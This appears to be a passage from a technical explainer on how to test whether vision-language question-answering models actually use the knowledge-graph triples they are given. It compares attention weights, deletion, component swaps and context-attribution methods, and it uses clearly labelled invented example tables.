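The remaining difference was 0.008, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.020. Over 200 questions, 0.008 amounts to fewer than two fully correct answers. In another variant, a separate program first scored how relevant each sentence was to the question. Real concepts then scored 0.221 and mismatched ones 0.211. The difference came from eight questions, seven of which improved. By a simple count of wins and losses, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. When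 Duggal and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 250-million-parameter flan-t5-base, both versions scored 0.281.

In one version of the repaired mechanism, each relevant concept received 3.5 times as much attention as each irrelevant one. But the average attention per concept was identical when the concepts came from another question, so the preference depended on the concepts' own features and not on the question.

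These results are strong evidence against interpreting attention ratios without a control, since one clear counterexample is enough to show the risk. They are much weaker evidence about whether graph-based attention can work in general, because both models are tiny by current standards and answered most questions wrongly. The concept vectors also mainly represented short labels whose content was already in the passages, so they added little information. But in knowledge-based visual question answering, the triple often contains information found in neither the image nor the question. A larger model given such facts might show a clear difference between real and mismatched knowledge.

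### What an average can hide

Removing the triples can change many of a model's answers without changing its accuracy. Suppose accuracy stays at 60% on 1,000 questions. 50 correct answers could have become wrong because the model needed the facts, while 50 wrong answers became correct because the facts had been misleading. The model would then have relied on the triples for at least 100 questions. Accuracy also stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another.

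Retrieved text can correct some answers and make others wrong. In *CC-VQA*, Hong, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B retrieved articles for 10,000 questions about images. Accuracy rose by 16.82%, but the model now got 10.53% of the questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the articles. The rise in accuracy is the net result of both changes.

Duggal and colleagues' experiments have the same pattern on a smaller scale. When they multiplied the numbers in *B* by 100, nine answers changed, but F1 moved only from 0.188 to 0.190. One version of the repaired second mechanism changed 27 answers on average, while F1 rose by 0.008. The count of changed answers is therefore worth reporting alongside the score. The count also needs a baseline, because many models give different answers when asked the same question again. Duggal and colleagues avoided this variation by always taking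 the model's most probable next word.

Even if none of 200 answers changes, the true share of questions affected could be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test might also include no examples of a rare kind of question, such as one about an obscure species absent from the training data. Testing such questions separately would be more informative than making the average more precise.

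### Why deleting a fact can mislead

Deleting facts can be a misleading test of reliance, because a model that always had facts in training may never have learned what to do without them. In one of Raman and colleagues' recommendation tests, a model called RippleNet scored 56.23 with its original graph, on a scale where 50 is random guessing. Deleting nearly all the edges reduced this to 45.98, below the 50.75 scored by a model without a graph.

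Losing the facts alone should have lowered RippleNet to about the level of the model without a graph. It did worse than guessing, so part of the drop probably came from receiving an input unlike anything in its training. In the film recommendations, deletion also left both models below the model without a graph, by about one point. Treating the entire drop as the value of the facts would overstate their value.

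This problem is especially awkward in GEL-VQA, which multiplies the triple's vector by the vector from the image and question. Setting the triple's vector to zero would make the whole product zero, so the model would give the same answer for every photograph and question. Accuracy would collapse, but the test would have removed the image and question along with the fact. In the version without the attention layer, setting only the tail to zero would make a third of the product zero.

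A replacement of the same type avoids this. If Mollusca replaces Cnidaria, the model still receives a normal tail vector and the rest of its input is intact. The altered triple is false, however, so it could still be unfamiliar to the model. The versions of GEL-VQA that train on correct triples never receive (jellyfish, phylum, Mollusca) in training, whereas the basic version trains on its own predictions and has probably received many false triples. The basic version is therefore safer to test with altered facts, and a change of answer from Cnidaria to Mollusca would be hard to explain as mere confusion.

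## Putting the tests together for one model

Suppose a paper prints an attention chart for the triple (jellyfish, phylum, Cnidaria) and concludes that "the model used the tail". Anyone who can run the trained model can check this by changing the triple and seeing what happens to the answer. A correct answer to the original question doesn't show that the model used the tail, since the answer could come from the triple or from training. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about text-only systems. The jellyfish test results below are invented.

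### Swapping one component at a time

The question first needs a small change because the dataset's version reveals the animal's class, Scyphozoa. The wording Kim and colleagues use for an ant avoids this: "Which phylum does the animal in the image belong to?"

The tester then fixes the triple that the model receives. GEL-VQA would otherwise predict its own, so the tester has to replace the predicted vectors before they reach the attention layer. Fixing the facts also separates using a fact from finding it, which is why *FIDES* (2026) tests text-only models on passages chosen in advance. The new tail has to be on the model's list of possible answers, or the model couldn't give it. (BOK-VQA's label for Arthropoda, the phylum of insects and crustaceans, is "arthropods".)

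The tester runs the conditions below in order, keeping the photograph and question the same. The original answer is the model's output with the intact triple, even if that output is wrong.

| Condition | Triple | Probability of Cnidaria | Change | Answer if the model follows the swap | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (jellyfish, phylum, Cnidaria) | 0.80 | | | Cnidaria |
| Head swapped | (butterfly, phylum, Cnidaria) | 0.72 | −0.08 | Arthropoda | Cnidaria |
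| Relation swapped | (jellyfish, class, Cnidaria) | 0.76 | −0.04 | Scyphozoa | Cnidaria |
| Tail swapped | (jellyfish, phylum, Arthropoda) | 0.15 | −0.65 | Arthropoda | Arthropoda |
| Triple from another question | (violin, range, 130) | 0.42 | −0.38 | 130 | Cnidaria |
| No triple | none | 0.45 | −0.35 | | Cnidaria |
| Uniform attention | (jellyfish, phylum, Cnidaria) | 0.79 | −0.01 | | Cnidaria |

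The tester replaces the head or tail of a triple with another entity of the same type, never reusing either original entity. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026), a paper about searching flawed knowledge graphs, describes this method. The tester should also check that the new triple is false, because some relations have several correct tails.

Removing a triple from GEL-VQA by setting its vectors to zero would also erase the image and question. Replacing them with average head, relation and tail vectors is safer, although the model has never received those either.

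In these results, the model used the tail. The violin triple lowers the probability of Cnidaria about as much as removing the triple does, so the triple's content matters, not just its presence. The claim is therefore right for this question, but uniform attention changes almost nothing, so the attention weights had very little effect on the answer.

### Why a followed swap is strong evidence

Removing the triple would not have revealed this on its own, because the model still answers Cnidaria without it.

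A swap is also more informative than a drop in accuracy, because the tester predicts the new answer. A disrupted model could give any wrong answer on its list, but only a few explanations fit a change to exactly Arthropoda. One is that the model defaults to Arthropoda, a common answer, when its prediction is uncertain. Repeating the swap with Mollusca and Chordata would rule this out if the answer changed to match each time.

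In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) applied this test to six text-only models. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages, such as a year, with a false one and asked the question again. An answer with the false value came from the passages, and one with the original value came from memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory, depending on the model. They argue that deletion is weaker evidence because it removes support from every possible answer and doesn't force the model to choose between two.

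Their experience also shows what can go wrong:

- They first changed the passages but not the titles, so a passage about 2029 could still have the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this, and dropping questions that contained the value, roughly halved the measured rates. If a prompt contains several triples, "Cnidaria" may likewise survive in (sea anemone, phylum, Cnidaria).
- Models resisted implausible replacements more. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original year in 4.6% of cases when the new one was 2 to 5 years away, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. For a jellyfish, Arthropoda is a fairer replacement than Angiospermae, the flowering plants.
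- Some answers fit neither category. In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B gave both values and objected that the source looked wrong. A model that does this has read the fact without accepting it, so these answers need a category of their own.

### Copying the tail or using the relation

A model that changes its answer to match a swapped tail may still not have used the rest of the triple. The relation swap in the table doesn't settle this. The answer could have stayed Cnidaria either because the model copies any tail it gets or because it detected that Cnidaria isn't a class and answered from training.

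In a better test, each explanation predicts a different answer. Agarwal (2026) ran such a test in *Relation Before Entity*, using facts that text-only models recall from training. Agarwal took a model's internal state from a prompt about the language of Japan and inserted it into a run about the capital of France. If the state carried a finished answer, the model would output "Japanese", but if it carried only the relation, the model would apply that relation to France and output "French". In the middle layers where the second effect was strongest, the models gave the equivalent of "French" in 79% to 86% of cases and copied the finished answer in at most 11%. Copying became common only in later layers.

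The same idea works for a supplied triple. The tester keeps the jellyfish photograph and the question about its phylum, but supplies (butterfly, class, Insecta).

| Answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Cnidaria | The model ignored or rejected the triple |
| Insecta | It copied the tail |
| Scyphozoa | It applied the supplied relation to the animal in the photograph |
| Arthropoda | It worked out the phylum of the supplied head or tail |

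A model that answers "Insecta" when asked for a phylum has given a class, so it can't have used the relation properly.

When a model receives many triples, the tester can shuffle the relations among them and leave the entities in place. *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026) includes this control for text-only models that generate scientific hypotheses, along with a version that keeps only the entity names. If the model does equally well with shuffled relations, it may be benefiting just from seeing the right words.

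A question that needs one more step is even harder. Given a triple that places jellyfish in Arthropoda, a model could be asked whether jellyfish have jointed legs. The model can't copy the answer, because it isn't in the triple. Failure would be hard to interpret, though, since *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that text-only models struggle with two-step questions after a single changed fact, sometimes ignoring the change and sometimes relying on it too heavily.

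### Changing the photograph and the question

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes three possible sources of an answer: the image, the supplied text and what the model learned in training. Swapping the photograph as well as the triple's tail helps to tell them apart. The table gives made-up probabilities for the answer "Cnidaria". The triple's head is always "jellyfish" and its relation is always "phylum".

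| Photograph | Tail is Cnidaria | Tail is Arthropoda |
|---|---|---|
| Jellyfish | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Butterfly | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Changing the tail lowers the probability by 0.65 with either photograph, and changing the photograph lowers it by 0.10 with either tail, so this model relies mostly on the tail. In GEL-VQA, which multiplies the two sources, the tail's effect could easily differ between photographs, so the tester should report all four numbers. The probability of Arthropoda is also worth recording, as *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* does for pairs of rival colours, to check that the probability Cnidaria loses goes to Arthropoda.

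To answer from the photograph, a model has to recognise the jellyfish and then remember its phylum, so the photograph's effect combines recognition and memory. To test memory separately, the tester can ask which phylum jellyfish belong to, without the photograph or the triple. If the model doesn't know, but answers correctly once it has the triple, the triple is the obvious source of the answer.

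In the question swap, the photograph and the intact triple stay the same, but the question becomes "Which animal in the image belongs to the phylum Cnidaria?" The answer should change to "jellyfish". If it stays "Cnidaria", the model is copying the triple's tail regardless of the question.

In GEL-VQA, the tester has to keep the triple fixed during these swaps too, or the model may predict a different one.

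### Scoring the attention weights

The tester can also compare the attention weights with the results of the swaps. For each question, the tester notes which component's swap lowered the original answer's probability most and which component had the largest weight. For the jellyfish question, the effects were 0.08 for the head, 0.04 for the relation and 0.65 for the tail. If the tail also had the largest weight, the question counts as one agreement.

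Questions where no swap has a noticeable effect should be treated separately, because the largest of three tiny effects is arbitrary. The tester should set a minimum effect beforehand and report how many questions fall below it. Averaging over several replacements prevents one unusually implausible swap from deciding the result.

Picking one of three components at random would agree a third of the time. Over 300 questions, the standard error of that figure is

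$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac13\times\tfrac23}{300}}\approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 percentage points, so agreement above about 39% is unlikely to be luck. This assumes that the 300 questions have different triples and that the tester chose the layer and attention head in advance. If someone tried 1,024 heads that each picked at random, the best would agree on roughly 42% of the questions. The remedy is to choose the head on one set of questions and score it on another.

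Beating chance is easy for a model whose attention nearly always favours the tail, as GEL-VQA's reportedly does, if the tail is usually what matters. The weights therefore also have to beat the fixed rule "always choose the tail", which doesn't require looking at the model at all. These are invented results for 300 questions:

| Largest weight on | Head swap had the largest effect | Relation swap had the largest effect | Tail swap had the largest effect | Total |
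|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 15 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Relation | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tail | 43 | 22 | 185 | 250 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 210 | 300 |

The weights agree with the swaps on 15 + 3 + 185 = 203 of the 300 questions, or 67.7%. Always choosing the tail does better, agreeing on 210, or 70%. A paper that compared the weights only with chance could still present the result as a striking success, because 67.7% is more than 12 standard errors above a third.

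The two methods differ only on the 50 questions where attention favoured the head or the relation. Attention was right on 18 of these, the fixed rule was right on 25, and neither was right on 7. The rule's lead of 7 questions could be chance, so these results don't show that attention is worse, but they give no reason to prefer it.

If the same 40 heads, 10 relations and 250 tails were assigned to the questions at random, they would agree with the swaps 61.3% of the time, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. The real weights did 6.4 points better, so they contain some information about what matters in individual questions, but too little to be useful for picking out the component.

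A stronger rule is to choose the component that contains the answer, which for many BOK-VQA questions is the head. The test set should include many questions answered by the head and many answered by the tail, so that always choosing the tail does much worse and good attention weights have a chance to stand out. If the model has a separate knowledge mechanism that can be switched off, the tests should also include the control that Duggal and colleagues used, which disables that mechanism.

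### Models that receive many triples

With 100 triples in a prompt, swapping every component of every triple takes 300 runs per question. It is cheaper to find the important triples first. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method for text-only models that does this with sentences, and it works in the same way with triples:

1. Run the model with everything and keep its answer.
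2. Remove a random subset of the triples, so that each has an even chance of staying, and record the probability of the original answer. Repeat this with new subsets.
3. Convert each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which triples were present.

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_iv_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if triple *i* was present and 0 if it wasn't, and $w_i$ is the triple's score. Log-odds suit a linear formula better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit, whereas a sum of effects on probabilities could exceed 1.

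The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes the total size of the scores, which sets most of them to exactly zero. This makes sense when only a few facts matter, and it requires fewer runs. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

The tester can check the scores by using them to predict the effect of new random removals. In these checks, ContextCite consistently matched or outperformed average attention, gradients and text similarity. Average attention came close in Llama-3-8B but did badly in Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later used similar removals to learn which attention heads to trust.

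*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the compute needed to remove one source at a time, partly by running a smaller model in place of the real one. The smaller the substitute, the less its scores match the real model's, so a claim about a particular model needs at least a final check on that model.

### When two facts are each enough

Removing triples one at a time can miss facts the model uses. Suppose the prompt contains both (jellyfish, phylum, Cnidaria) and (Scyphozoa, phylum, Cnidaria), and the model can answer from either. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter.

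| Triples present | Actual log-odds of Cnidaria | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 3 |
| Jellyfish triple only | 2 | 1 |
| Scyphozoa triple only | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | −2 | −1 |

Random subsets do better, because some of them leave out both triples. Without the LASSO penalty, the best linear fit is −1 + 2$v_1$ + 2$v_2$. Each triple therefore scores 2, only half of the 4 by which the log-odds fall when both are removed. With five such triples, each would score 0.25, because a triple makes a difference only when the other four are missing.

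Adding a term for the pair changes the formula to −2 + 4$v_1$ + 4$v_2$ − 4$v_1v_2$, which matches all four rows. A negative pair term suggests that the two facts can replace each other, and a positive one suggests that the model needs both. *SPEX* (2025) finds such combinations in long inputs and predicts the effects of removal much better than methods that give each source a single score. *ProxySPEX* (2025) is a later version that needs fewer runs.

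Redundant facts are common. Hong and colleagues found substantial redundancy in the articles retrieved for knowledge-based visual question answering, which averaged 107 sentences each. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of redundancy in long illustrated documents, where a number in a chart often reappears in the text. They chose questions whose fact had at least one copy and tested three vision–language models and a text-only model. In 41% to 56% of the correctly answered cases, the model still answered correctly when they covered the marked location, but not when they covered every known copy. On the text-only model, ContextCite gave a passage with copies elsewhere about a third of the score of a unique passage.

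The remedy is to remove all the triples that could supply the answer as a group, and to remove a random group of the same size as a control. This shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used. Giving each copy a different false tail, such as Arthropoda in one and Mollusca in the other, might show which one it used, although contradictory triples could also change how the model behaves.

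What the model learned in training acts as one more copy that the tester can't remove. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained text-only models on some of the passages that they later supplied as context. Three of the four attribution methods tested, including ContextCite, then tended to give lower scores. None of the four could tell trained passages from new ones much better than guessing.

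They also recommend testing the top-ranked passages both by removing them and by supplying them alone. In Qwen3-32B, the three passages that one method ranked highest recovered the full benefit of the context when supplied alone, but removing them eliminated only 44% of that benefit. They were sufficient but not necessary, so a tester who only removed them would have underrated them.

Low removal scores therefore can't show that an answer came from memory. When Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite to separate the answers that followed their swaps from those that didn't, it did no better than chance. Because their swaps defined the right classification, this result shows that removal and swapping measure different things, not that ContextCite is wrong about the effects of removal. A triple that matters in the removal test still needs a tail swap before anyone can say that the model used its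 tail.

### The strongest claim each result allows

Each sentence in the table applies only to the model and the kind of questions tested, and should come with the share of questions that fit the pattern.

| Pattern of results | Strongest sentence a report may write |
|---|---|
| Only the attention weights are known | "The attention layer gave the tail the largest weight." |
| Uniform attention leaves the answers and their probabilities almost unchanged | "The answers did not depend on how the layer divided its weight." |
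| Accuracy falls without a triple, but a triple from another question works as well as the right one | "The model needed a triple as input, but we found no benefit from the right fact." |
| Accuracy falls without the triple and with one from another question, and nobody tried component swaps | "The model answered better with the right triple." |
| Neither removing the triple nor swapping its components changes the answers | "We found no sign that the answers depended on the triple." |
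| The answer follows the head swap but not the tail swap | "The model used the head to identify the subject and did not take its answer from the tail." |
| The answer follows the tail swap but survives removal | "The model followed the tail when it had one, but could also answer without it." |
| The answer follows the tail swap, and the model repeats the tail when the question asks for something else | "The model copied the tail." |
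| The answer follows the tail swap only when the relation fits the question, and changes to the head when the question asks for it | "The model used the tail, and its use of the tail depended on the relation and the question." |
| Removing one triple changes nothing, but removing every triple that supplies the answer does | "The answer depended on this information, but we do not know which triple supplied it." |
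| The largest weight matches the largest swap effect more often than chance, but no more often than "always choose the tail" | "The weights were no better than a fixed rule at identifying the component that mattered." |
| The largest weight beats chance and the fixed rules on new questions | "In this model, the weights helped to predict which component mattered most." |
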